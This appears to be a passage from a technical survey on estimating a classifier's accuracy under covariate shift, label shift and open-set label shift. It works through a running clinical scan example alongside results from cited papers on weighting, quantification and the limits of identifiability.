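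A cruder guarantee needs only a limit on the weights. Ben-David (2012) observes in his slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, that under covariate shift the target error is at most the source error times the largest weight. In the running example, the target error is at most 0.20 × 1.45 = 0.29, so accuracy is at least 71%. The bound is more useful for very accurate classifiers. If the source error is 0.1% and no weight exceeds 10, the target error is at most 1%.

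### Estimating the weights

The effective sample size calculation treats the weights as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the inputs. Estimating the source and target distributions separately is difficult when the inputs are high-dimensional. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead pool the source and target inputs and fit a model that predicts which population each input came from. The predicted odds that an input came from the target rather than the source are proportional to w(x). In the running example, a pool of 1,000 inputs from each population contains 420 a's from the target and 600 from the source. The odds for a are 420/600 = 0.7, which is its weight.

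This works well when each kind of input occurs many times or when the odds vary smoothly with the input. Without such structure, even small weights can be impossible to learn. Suppose a million inputs are equally common in the source, half of them belong to each class, and the labels follow no pattern. The target contains only the inputs of one class, and the analyst does not know which. The weights are 2 for that class and 0 for the other, so overlap and covariate shift both hold, and the effective sample size is n/2. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has a target accuracy of either 1 or 0. But with 100 labelled source examples and 100 target inputs, the chance that any input appears in both samples is at most 1%, and when none does, the analyst cannot tell from the data which class the target contains.

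Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove a theorem of this kind for learning in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Even if no weight exceeds 2 and the learner knows a simple family containing a perfect classifier for the target, the required sample grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a million inputs, a learner that must get the target error below 10% with 90% probability needs at least 775 source examples and target inputs combined. The minimum is much larger for photographs, because there are vastly more than a million possible photographs. Ben-David and Urner also find that most of the sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect. Guarantees with smaller samples need a further assumption, for example that similar inputs usually have the same label.

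An alternative to weighting is to model the classifier's correctness. The analyst uses the labelled source data to estimate r(x), the probability that f is right on input x, and averages r(x) over the target inputs. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) combines this with weighting in a "doubly robust" estimator. For accuracy, it is

E_t[r(x)] + E_s[w(x) · (1{f(x) = y} − r(x))],

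where E_t averages over the target inputs. The second term corrects the first, and the sum is right in large samples if either r or w is right.

Suppose the analyst overestimates r(a) as 0.90 instead of 0.75. The first term becomes 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.875 = 0.8855. The correction is 0.60 × 0.7 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.063, which brings the estimate back to 0.8225. If r is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 0.8225. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Where the source has few examples, r(x) is largely an extrapolation and the weights are too unstable to correct it.

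### When covariate shift is credible

Covariate shift follows if the process that decides which cases end up in the labelled source data uses only the recorded inputs. Suppose source cases are a selection from the target population, and let S = 1 mark the selected ones. If selection depends on x alone, then P(S = 1 | x, y) = P(S = 1 | x), and Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) = P(y | x).

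A hospital that deliberately labels more scans with a shadow than without one satisfies this condition, as long as it chooses at random among scans of each kind.

Selection often depends on more than the classifier's input. Suppose half of the clinic's source patients with input a are young, with a 10% chance of disease, and half are old, with a 40% chance, so 25% of them have the disease, as in the source table. If 80% of the target patients with input a are old, the figure rises to 34%, even though the risk at each age has not changed. The classifier is then right for 66% of patients with input a instead of 75%. If nothing changes for b, target accuracy is 0.42 × 0.66 + 0.5075, or about 0.785, but weighting by the scan alone still gives 0.8225.

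Weighting by scan and age together fixes this, but it requires the patients' ages in both populations. Steingrimsson and colleagues note more generally that making P(y|x) stable may require far more variables than are worth including in the prediction model. Adding them makes covariate shift more plausible, but it tends to reduce the effective sample size and can destroy overlap. A variable can help only if both datasets include it.

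Other changes alter P(y|x) no matter how many patient characteristics the hospital records. A new definition of the disease changes which patients count as ill, and a new scanner may produce shadows where the old one did not. The analyst cannot detect such a change from target inputs alone, because when the source and target inputs overlap, some target distribution always matches both the observed inputs and the source's P(y|x). Without labels, the analyst can still check whether the inputs overlap and how unequal the weights are.

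### Source data with selective labels

So far every source case has had a label. The bank that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid has labels only for the loans it approved, and a hospital knows the results only of the tests that its doctors ordered. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study covariate shift when the source has such selective labels. They state four conditions under which the target risk (the average loss in the target) is identifiable. Two of them match the conditions that Steingrimsson and colleagues use for fully labelled clinical data:

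| Requirement | Name in Ulichney and Coston | Counterpart in Steingrimsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Among source cases with the same x, having a label is unrelated to what the label is | Selection on observables | None, since every source case has a label |
| P(y\|x) is the same in source and target | Covariate shift | Conditional independence of outcome and population |
| Every kind of source case has at least some fixed chance of having a label | Positivity | None |
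| The source covers the target | Bounded likelihood ratio: w(x) never exceeds some constant | Positivity: every target input can occur in the source |

"Positivity" refers to labelling in one paper and to overlap in the other. A bounded ratio is a stricter condition than overlap. For example, the normal distributions above overlap everywhere, but their weights have no upper limit.

Let D = 1 if a source case has a label and D = 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of a label for source cases with input x. Applied to accuracy, the identification formula of Ulichney and Coston is

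A_t(f) = E_s[w(x) · (D/π(x)) · 1{f(x) = y}].

The factor D/π(x) makes each labelled case also represent similar unlabelled cases. If doctors test a random half of the a's and all of the b's, each labelled a gets weight 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and the result is again 0.8225. The effective sample size falls from 0.88n to 0.70n, where n is the number of source cases, labelled or not.

Suppose the doctors notice symptoms that nobody records, and among patients with input a they test 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The ill then make up 57% of the tested patients with input a, but 25% of all patients with that input. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.6875 instead of 0.8225, and more data would not reduce the error. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither selection on observables nor covariate shift is directly testable from the observable data, while positivity is partly testable.

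Their experiments use records from US intensive care units. One combines real patient data from a source hospital and three hospitals with different patients with simulated outcomes and labelling, so that the true risk is known. A doubly robust estimator that corrected for both problems had the smallest bias in all three hospitals. Its total error was among the lowest, but in two hospitals a method that corrected for only one problem did about as well, and in the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. When they applied the estimators to real laboratory results, the estimates sometimes differed considerably, but without the missing labels they could not tell which was closest.

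Ulichney and Coston then violated each condition in turn in simulated data. Their estimator stayed roughly unbiased when labels became scarce or weights became extreme in some regions. When an unrecorded variable affected both the labelling and the outcome, or when P(y|x) differed between source and target, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew.

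## Is label shift enough to recover accuracy?

Under label shift, P(x|y) stays the same, but P(y|x) usually changes with the class frequencies, so the covariate-shift formula no longer applies. The classifier's accuracy on each class is still the same in the source and the target, so it can be estimated from labelled source data. Overall target accuracy is the average of these per-class accuracies, weighted by the target's class frequencies. The unlabelled target inputs determine those frequencies if the source contains every target class and the classes' input distributions differ enough.

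### From predicted labels to class frequencies

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the fact that a fixed classifier's prediction depends on the class only through the input. If P(x|y) stays the same, then so does the share of each class that receives each predicted label. The share of target inputs with predicted label i is therefore

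P_t(f(x) = i) = Σ_y P_s(f(x) = i | y) · P_t(y).

The analyst can compute the left-hand side by running the classifier on target inputs, and can estimate the rates P_s(f(x) = i | y) from labelled source data. Only the class frequencies P_t(y) are unknown. Each possible label gives one linear equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns.

In the running example, f predicts class 0 for 90% of class 0 and 30% of class 1. In the target it predicts class 0 for 42% of inputs. If q is the share of class 0 in the target, then

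0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.42, so 0.6q = 0.12 and q = 0.2.

Class 0 has fallen from 50% to 20% of the population. Since f is right on 90% of class 0 and 70% of class 1, its target accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74, whereas covariate shift gave 0.8225 from the same observations. The whole target table is now known:

| Target under label shift | Class 0 | Class 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
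| Input b | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most a's now belong to class 1, so f misclassifies most of them. A classifier that always predicted class 1 would do better, with an accuracy of 0.80.

Garg and colleagues write the same result as a weighted average over the source, with one weight w(y) = P_t(y)/P_s(y) for each class:

A_t(f) = E_s[w(y) · 1{f(x) = y}].

Here the weights are 0.4 for class 0 and 1.6 for class 1, so the target accuracy is 0.4 × 0.45 + 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.74. Each class has one weight, so a problem with ten classes needs only ten weights, however many kinds of input there are.

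Researchers call the estimation of class frequencies "quantification". The simplest method, counting predicted labels, would put class 0 at 42% of the target instead of 20%. It would be wrong even without a shift, because f predicts class 0 for 60% of the source, where the true share is 50%. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, the correction is for the classifier's errors, not for the shift. Lipton and colleagues trace the correction to epidemiology in the 1960s.

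Their example is a pneumonia classifier developed when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. They suspect that the true rate is above 5%. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. If p is the share of patients with pneumonia, then 0.6p + 0.0004(1 − p) = 0.05, so p is about 8.3%. Accuracy has fallen from 99.9% to 96.7%, although the classifier catches the same share of cases as before.

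### When the class frequencies have a unique solution

Lipton and colleagues state three assumptions:

1. Label shift holds.
2. Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
3. The confusion matrix, which lists the source probability of each combination of predicted and true label, is invertible.

The source may contain classes that the target lacks. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 9 and used on binary numbers, where only 0 and 1 occur. The linear system then gives the other eight digits a frequency of zero.

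The analyst can check invertibility with labelled source data. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if both classes occur and the classifier predicts class 0 at a different rate for each. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate. Swapping f's two predicted labels would reduce its source accuracy to 20%, but the equations would still give q = 0.2.

The equations can also use a different predictor from the classifier whose accuracy is in question. A classifier that always predicts class 1 produces the same predictions for every mix of classes, so its own confusion matrix can't be used to find the mix. But f's predictions show that class 1 makes up 80% of the target, so the constant classifier's accuracy is 80%.

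With more than two classes, differing rates are not enough. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the class frequencies are identifiable if the distributions P(x|y) are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless every weight is zero. This condition fails, for example, if one class has the same input distribution as a mixture of others.

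Suppose the source also contains a class 2, and 60% of its members show input a. An equal mixture of classes 0 and 1 has the same share of a's, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Two of the solutions that fit the 42% of a's in the target are:

| Share of class 0 | Share of class 1 | Share of class 2 | Share of a's | Accuracy of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

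The classifier never predicts class 2, so it is wrong on every member of that class. Its accuracy could be anything from 0.42 to 0.74. No choice of rates would remove this ambiguity, because three distributions over two possible inputs cannot be linearly independent.

Linear independence is necessary "in general" because without it some target populations have more than one solution, although others may have only one. If 90% of target inputs were a's, every target case would have to belong to class 0, because a is less common in the other two classes. The accuracy of f would therefore have to be 90%, despite the linear dependence.

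### Estimation by maximum likelihood

Lipton and colleagues call their method black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's output. The main alternative, from Saerens and colleagues (2002), uses the probabilities that many classifiers report. It looks for the class weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. For given weights, the probability of input x is

P_s(x) · Σ_y w(y) · P_s(y|x).

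The factor P_s(x) does not depend on the weights, so the method maximises the average over target inputs of log Σ_y w(y) · P_s(y|x), while requiring that the resulting class frequencies add up to 1. In the running example, substituting w(0) = 2q and w(1) = 2(1 − q) turns this average into

0.42 · log(0.5 + q) + 0.58 · log(1.75 − 1.5q).

The maximum is at q = 0.2, as before.

In practice the true P_s(y|x) is unknown, so the analyst uses the classifier's reported probabilities instead. Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that this still gives the right weights with unlimited data under two conditions. First, the distributions of these probabilities within each class must be linearly independent, in a slightly stricter sense when the probabilities vary continuously. Second, the classifier must be canonically calibrated on the source, meaning that among source inputs with the same list of reported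 probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) also proves that calibration and linear independence are enough for a consistent estimate.

The method misestimates accuracy when the classifier is overconfident. Suppose the running example's classifier reports 95% confidence in its label for every input, when the correct figures are 75% for a and 87.5% for b. The maximum then moves to q = 0.41, and the estimated accuracy becomes 0.78 instead of 0.74. At a reported confidence of 100%, the method would just count predicted labels and return q = 0.42. The black-box method avoids this error because it uses the predicted labels and ignores the reported confidence.

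The likelihood method can get the target class frequencies wrong even when each class is calibrated separately. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* gives an example with three classes and six inputs in which the reported probability of each class is correct on average, but the three probabilities are not correct together. The true target frequencies are 80%, 10% and 10%, but the method returns about 83.5%, 8% and 8.5%.

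Neural networks are often poorly calibrated after training, so analysts usually adjust the predicted probabilities using held-out source data before applying this method. This adjustment doesn't require target labels.

Both methods choose weights so that a summary of the source inputs has the same distribution as in the target. The black-box method summarises each input by its predicted label, and the likelihood method uses the full list of reported probabilities. For a calibrated classifier, the linear independence condition holds exactly when a "soft" confusion matrix, which sums probabilities instead of counting predicted labels, is invertible. The two methods therefore require the same separation between classes.

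The black-box method keeps less information than the likelihood method, since it treats a predicted label of 1 the same whether the classifier is 51% or 99% confident. In experiments on simulated data and two image datasets, Garg, Wu and colleagues found that the likelihood method's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave the likelihood method only the confusion matrix, it did about as well as the black-box method. They attribute its advantage to the finer summary of the classifier's outputs rather than to maximum likelihood itself. In the running example the two methods agree exactly, because there are only two inputs and the predicted label shows which one occurred.

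### What happens when the classes are hard to distinguish

An invertible matrix can still give a poor estimate. Let m be the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class 0, and let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of classes 0 and 1 that it assigns to class 0. Then

q = (m − r₁)/(r₀ − r₁).

The error in q is the error in m divided by r₀ − r₁. In the running example this difference is 0.6, so an error of 0.01 in m becomes an error of about 0.017 in q. If the difference were 0.1, the same error in m would become an error of 0.1 in q. For a given value of m, the analyst would then need 36 times as many target inputs to get the same sampling error in q as in the running example.

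The effect on accuracy also depends on how unevenly the classifier performs. Its accuracy is r₀ on class 0 and 1 − r₁ on class 1, and an error in q matters in proportion to the gap between them. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.01 in m when the rates themselves are known:

| r₀ and r₁ | Accuracy on class 0 and class 1 | Error in class frequency | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 90% and 70% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
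| 0.90 and 0.80 | 90% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 55% and 55% | 0.10 | 0 |

In the last row, class frequencies do not affect accuracy. The same is true of any classifier that is right on the same share r of every class, because A_t(f) = Σ_y P_t(y) · r = r for every mix of classes. Such a classifier keeps its source accuracy under label shift even if its confusion matrix is singular. For example, a coin toss between two classes has a singular matrix but is 50% accurate in any population.

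When accuracy differs between classes, a change in the mix of classes usually changes overall accuracy. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) uses this decomposition by class to examine whether accuracy measured on source data still holds after label shift. The decomposition also bounds target accuracy without target data. If no new class appears, target accuracy lies between the lowest and highest class accuracies, which are 70% and 90% in the running example.

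For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights, with high probability, by a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where n is the number of labelled source examples, k the number of classes and m now the number of target inputs. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which is large when a class has become much more common. The quantity σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being singular. Lipton and colleagues call it the smallest eigenvalue, but their proof bounds the size of the inverse matrix, which requires the smallest singular value.

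Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the frequency of the rarest source class. If 0.1% of source patients have pneumonia, the theorem applies only when n exceeds about 1.7 billion. The method itself needs far fewer examples. Among 100,000 labelled X-rays, about 100 would show pneumonia, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points.

*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) proposes expressing the uncertainty by treating the linear system as a set of constraints instead of inverting an estimated matrix. In the running example, suppose the analyst knows each of the two rates to within 0.02 and the 42% to within 0.01. Class 0 could then make up 15% to 25% of the target, and accuracy could be between about 71% and 77%.

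### When label shift is credible

Label shift is most plausible when the class causes the input. Lipton and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. Label shift also arises when developers collect equal numbers of each class for training but the real frequencies are unequal.

But an epidemic can change who gets tested as well as how many people are ill. If more patients come in early, with mild disease, ill patients may look different from those in the source. Suppose 40% of class 1 now show input a instead of 30%. Since 42% of the target shows a, class 0 must make up only 4% of the population. The accuracy of f is then 0.612, but an analyst who relied on the old rate would report 0.74.

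Target predictions alone cannot reveal such a change in the rates. Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, note that if the error rates are unknown, the predictions also fit a perfect classifier. Here, that classifier would be 100% accurate on a target where 42% of examples belong to class 0.

Fiksel and colleagues estimate how many children die of each cause from verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms before death. A classifier developed in one population may have different error rates in another, so they estimate the rates in the target population using some target labels, from a small sample of deaths with known or probable causes. The causes may occur with different frequencies in that sample and in the rest of the target, as they might in hospitals and in the community. But the symptoms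 for each cause must have the same distribution in both, so they still assume label shift between these two parts of the target.

### Classes that the source does not contain

A diagnostic classifier developed before 2020 had no training examples of COVID-19. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study this situation in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. They assume label shift among the known classes but allow one new class to appear. A classifier that can return only the old labels is wrong on every member of the new class, so its accuracy depends on how common that class is.

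The target inputs do not determine how many cases belong to a new class. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* by moving some members of each known class into the new one. In the running example, moving a quarter of class 0 and a quarter of class 1 into a new class 2 changes the class frequencies to 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. The inputs stay the same, with a's still making up 42%, but the accuracy of f falls from 0.74 to 0.555. Moving a larger share lowers the accuracy further, to zero if every case belongs to the new class. If a new class is possible, 0.74 is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy.

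An anchor set can restore identification. This is a set of inputs that only one class produces. Suppose a closer look at the scans reveals two patterns, one found in 20% of class 0 and the other in 10% of class 1, and neither found in any other class. If these patterns appear in 3% and 6% of target scans, the class frequencies follow by division:

- Class 0 makes up 0.03/0.20 = 15% of the target.
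- Class 1 makes up 0.06/0.10 = 60%.
- The new class makes up the remaining 25%.

The accuracy of f is therefore 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.555. In general, if R is an anchor set for class y, then P_t(y) = P_t(x in R)/P_s(x in R | y).

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton call the existence of an anchor set for every known class "strong positivity" and prove that it is sufficient. They prove the same of separability, which requires that the known classes be linearly independent and that the new class never produce an input that occurs in the source. Suppose again that a tenth of target inputs are of a third kind that the source lacks, and that a and b keep their relative shares. Under separability, the inputs of the third kind are exactly the members of the new class, so accuracy is 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666.

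The known classes must at least be linearly independent in some region free of the new class, but this weaker condition is not sufficient to identify the class frequencies. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton construct a case in which two regions fit this description and lead to different class frequencies. The analyst would need to know which region is really free of the new class.

Source data can show that a pattern occurs in only one known class, but they contain no examples of the new class, so the claim that the new class never shows the pattern must come from subject knowledge. If 12% of the new class did show the pattern used for class 0, that pattern would appear in 6% of target scans instead of 3%. The analyst would then estimate class 0 at 30%, the new class at 10%, and accuracy at 0.69 instead of 0.555.

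Finite samples can bias the estimate in the same direction. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton found that estimating each known class's share separately and assigning the remainder to the new class grossly underestimates the new class's share when there are many known classes. This makes the estimated accuracy too high for a classifier that cannot predict the new class. Their method estimates the relative frequencies of the known classes, reweights the source data to match, and then makes a single estimate of the new class's share.

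Liu and colleagues object that many common distributions have no anchor sets. For example, if the new class is normally distributed, no region excludes it. They instead assume that the logarithm of the ratio between any two class distributions is a linear function of chosen features of the input. With the input itself as the feature, this includes normal distributions with equal variances. If the classes are distinct and the new class is present, its share is identifiable even when it overlaps with the others. This replaces an assumption about where the new class occurs with one about the shape of its distribution, and there are no labelled examples of the new class to check either assumption.

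These results still require P(x|y) to stay the same for the known classes. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that without label shift, strong positivity is not enough to learn to recognise the new class. Its proof uses four possible inputs and two target populations in which the new class makes up half of the cases. Both populations produce the same observations, but different inputs belong to the new class in each. A class can also be missing from only part of the source, as when photographs show waterbirds on land but never on water. For this case, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes label shift within each background.

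## Can the data show which assumption holds?

From a source accuracy of 0.80, covariate shift implies that accuracy in the running example has risen to 0.8225, and label shift implies that it has fallen to 0.74. The full target tables behind the two answers are:

| Assumption | a, class 0 | a, class 1 | b, class 0 | b, class 1 | Accuracy of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.315 | 0.105 | 0.0725 | 0.5075 | 0.8225 |
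| Label shift | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Both rows contain 42% a's and 58% b's, and both are paired with the same source table. A procedure for choosing between them therefore picks label shift equally often whichever row is true, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases. By the two-worlds argument, any estimate of accuracy has an expected error of at least 0.041, half the difference between the two accuracies, in one of the two cases.

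Outside information can rule out an assumption. Class 1 makes up 61% of the target under covariate shift and 80% under label shift, so if a disease registry showed a true share near 80%, that would refute covariate shift. It would not establish label shift, because many joint distributions have 42% a's and 80% class 1, and the accuracy of f could still be anything from 0.38 to 0.78.

A few target labels would distinguish the two tables. Among target a's, 25% belong to class 1 under covariate shift and 57% under label shift. An analyst who labelled 50 randomly chosen a's and counted those in class 1 could choose between the tables with an error rate of about 1%.

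### Two assumptions and one classifier

This conflict is an instance of the earlier result that no single method works for every kind of shift, which Garg and colleagues state as their Corollary 1. In their own example, the input is a single number. A share α of the source belongs to class 0, whose inputs have the normal density φ₁, and the rest belongs to class 1, with density φ₂. The two densities have the same standard deviation but different means. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two densities, with a different share β in place of α:

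p_s(x) = αφ₁(x) + (1 − α)φ₂(x) and p_t(x) = βφ₁(x) + (1 − β)φ₂(x).

These target inputs are consistent with label shift if class 0 now has frequency β. They are also consistent with covariate shift, because normal densities are positive everywhere.

Garg and colleagues conclude that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. This is incorrect, because one term in their appendix has the wrong sign. The difference can be derived separately for the two possible predictions:

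- Where f predicts 1, its errors are the members of class 0. Their density is αφ₁p_t/p_s under covariate shift and βφ₁ under label shift. Substituting the mixtures for p_t and p_s gives a difference of (α − β)φ₁φ₂/p_s.
- Where f predicts 0, its errors are the members of class 1. Their density is (1 − α)φ₂p_t/p_s under covariate shift and (1 − β)φ₂ under label shift. The difference is now −(α − β)φ₁φ₂/p_s.

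Writing E₁ for the error rate under covariate shift and E₂ for the error rate under label shift, we get

E₁ − E₂ = (α − β) · [∫_{f=1} φ₁φ₂/p_s dx − ∫_{f=0} φ₁φ₂/p_s dx].

The published formula in effect adds the two integrals, so the difference would never be zero when α and β differ. With the correct minus sign, the integrals cancel when the source classes are equally common and f switches from one class to the other midway between the two means, because the two sides are then mirror images.

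For example, let the means be −1 and 1, with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and a threshold at 0. The classifier is right on 84% of each class, so under label shift its accuracy is 84% for any mix of classes. Under covariate shift its accuracy is also 84%, because the classifier is equally reliable at x and −x, and the combined share of inputs at those two points is the same in the source and target.

The corollary still holds because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs between the two assumptions. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has an accuracy of 0.80 under label shift and about 0.67 under covariate shift. More generally, whenever two assumptions imply different label probabilities for some target inputs, the construction in Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1 produces a classifier whose accuracy depends on which assumption holds.

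The derivation does not require normal densities, so it also applies to the running example, where φ₁φ₂/p_s is 0.9 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.45 for a and 0.1 × 0.7/0.4 = 0.175 for b. Since f predicts 1 only for b, E₁ − E₂ = 0.3 × (0.175 − 0.45) = −0.0825, which matches 0.74 − 0.8225.

If both assumptions give nearly the same accuracy estimate for a classifier, an analyst doesn't need to choose between them. But the estimate may still be wrong if neither assumption holds.

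### What target inputs can refute

Label shift limits which distributions of target inputs are possible. Lecestre (2025) points out in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that the source and target inputs must both be mixtures of the same class distributions. In the running example, the share of a's is 90% in class 0 and 30% in class 1, so under label shift it must be between 30% and 90% in any target. If a's made up only 20% of the target, the equation from the previous section would give class 0 a frequency of −1/6. Unless sampling error explained it, such a result would refute label shift.

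The test is stricter when there are more kinds of input than classes. Suppose the a's divide into two patterns. The first occurs in 60% of class 0 and 10% of class 1, and the second in 30% of class 0 and 20% of class 1. If a's make up 42% of the target, label shift still implies that class 0 makes up 20% of it, so the patterns should appear in 20% and 22% of target inputs. If they appear in 30% and 12% instead, the total is still 42%, but label shift is false.

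When the target inputs fail the mixture test, the data exclude label shift. Tasche writes that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, which is correct only when the inputs pass the test.

Target inputs cannot refute covariate shift if the source covers the target, but that doesn't make it safe to assume covariate shift when label shift fails. With 20% a's, assuming covariate shift gives an accuracy of 0.85, but without that assumption the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

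Passing the mixture test does not prove label shift either. Suppose the class frequencies change as in the label-shift table, but doctors also adopt a new definition of the disease, under which half of the ill patients with input a count as healthy. This moves 0.12 of the population from "a with class 1" to "a with class 0", so the accuracy of f is 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 instead of 0.74. The new definition does not change the inputs, so they still pass any test that they would pass under label shift alone.

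When there are many kinds of input, a close match may still be evidence against some alternatives. For example, if ill patients now looked different, a mixture of the old class distributions would probably not fit. But the match is not evidence against a change in the labels that leaves the inputs as they were.

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares its untestable assumptions to "no unmeasured confounding", the assumption in causal inference that no unrecorded factor affects both a treatment and its outcome. In both cases a test would need data the analyst does not have, so the paper calls background knowledge of plausible shifts critical.

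### Why a change in the inputs is not a measure of harm

Many monitoring methods compare the source and target inputs and raise an alarm when they differ. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, notes that distances between input distributions are blind to changes in P(y|x). To separate the two kinds of change, Oda pools examples from both populations and lets Z record which population each came from. Then

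I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information the input gives about the population, and the second is the information the label adds once the input is known.

In the running example, with equal numbers from each population, the first term is about 0.024 bits under both assumptions. The second term is zero under covariate shift and about 0.050 bits under label shift. An alarm based on inputs would therefore go off equally often in both cases, even though accuracy rises by about two percentage points in one and falls by six in the other.

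A bigger change in the inputs does not necessarily lower accuracy. If every target input were a b, the inputs would differ much more from the source, but under covariate shift accuracy would rise to 87.5%.

Oda estimates the second term by training two models to guess which population an example came from. One uses only the input, while the other also uses the label, so this method requires labels from both populations. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the inputs, the labels, their joint distribution and each conditional distribution. Only the test for the inputs works without target labels.

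### Do inputs cause labels, or labels inputs?

Researchers usually choose between the two assumptions on causal grounds. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the process by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is. If C is the cause and E the effect, a change in P(C) gives no reason to expect a change in P(E|C), and vice versa.

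When inputs cause labels, P(y|x) describes how they do so, so a change in the distribution of inputs suggests covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting from a genetic sequence how a cell will cut and rejoin the RNA copied from it. The sequences differ between species, but the basic mechanism may be the same.

When labels cause inputs, P(x|y) describes how labels produce inputs, and changing only the class frequencies produces label shift. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image on the page. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects, as in this case.

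When only target inputs are available, the causal argument is weaker for label shift than for covariate shift. If inputs cause labels, a change in P(x) is a change in the cause, and there is no particular reason to expect P(y|x) to change. If labels cause inputs, a change in P(x) could result from a change in the class frequencies or in the process that produces the inputs.

Suppose the disease is as common as before, but a new scanner adds a shadow to 30% of scans that would otherwise have none. The share of a's falls from 60% to 42%, as observed. It falls from 90% to 63% among healthy patients and from 30% to 21% among ill patients. The classifier is now right on 63% of healthy patients and 79% of ill patients, so its accuracy is 0.71. This is below both the 0.74 computed under label shift and the 0.8225 computed under covariate shift, so those two values do not bound the true accuracy.

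Schölkopf and colleagues offer what they describe as rough ideas for telling whether the class frequencies or the process changed. These ideas need further assumptions, such as that the input equals a fixed function of the label plus independent noise. Under that assumption, the distribution of inputs from two well-separated classes would have two humps. A change in class frequencies would alter the humps' relative sizes, and a change in the noise would alter their shapes. Schölkopf and colleagues also note that the joint distribution of two variables does not show which causes the other unless one restricts the possible processes, so even the causal direction usually has to come from subject knowledge.

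Inputs can also include both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies this case and finds that covariate shift requires the change of population not to act directly on the effects. Smoking and a scan provide an example if we suppose that:

- half of the source patients smoke, and all of the target patients do;
- 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the disease, in both populations;
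- the scan depends on smoking only through the disease.

The disease then affects 50% of source patients and 80% of target patients, and a's make up 42% of target scans. This is label shift for a classifier that uses only the scan, but covariate shift for one that also uses the patient's smoking status, because the risk given the scan and smoking status is unchanged. An analyst with smoking records could also weight the source patients by smoking status and get the correct accuracy of 0.74 for f. Whether a population has undergone covariate shift or label shift therefore depends on the classifier's inputs.

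### How the data were selected

A record of how the source cases were chosen can justify an assumption better than a causal argument, because someone can check the record. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as the result of sampling cases according to their inputs, for instance because some kinds of case are harder or more expensive to collect. Selecting on x alone leaves P(y|x) unchanged, as shown in the section on covariate shift.

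By the same reasoning, selecting on the label alone leaves P(x|y) unchanged. A study that recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy patients selects on the label alone if it recruits at random within each group. But this argument covers only differences due to selection. If the target data also come from a new scanner, the relation between x and y may change under either sampling rule.

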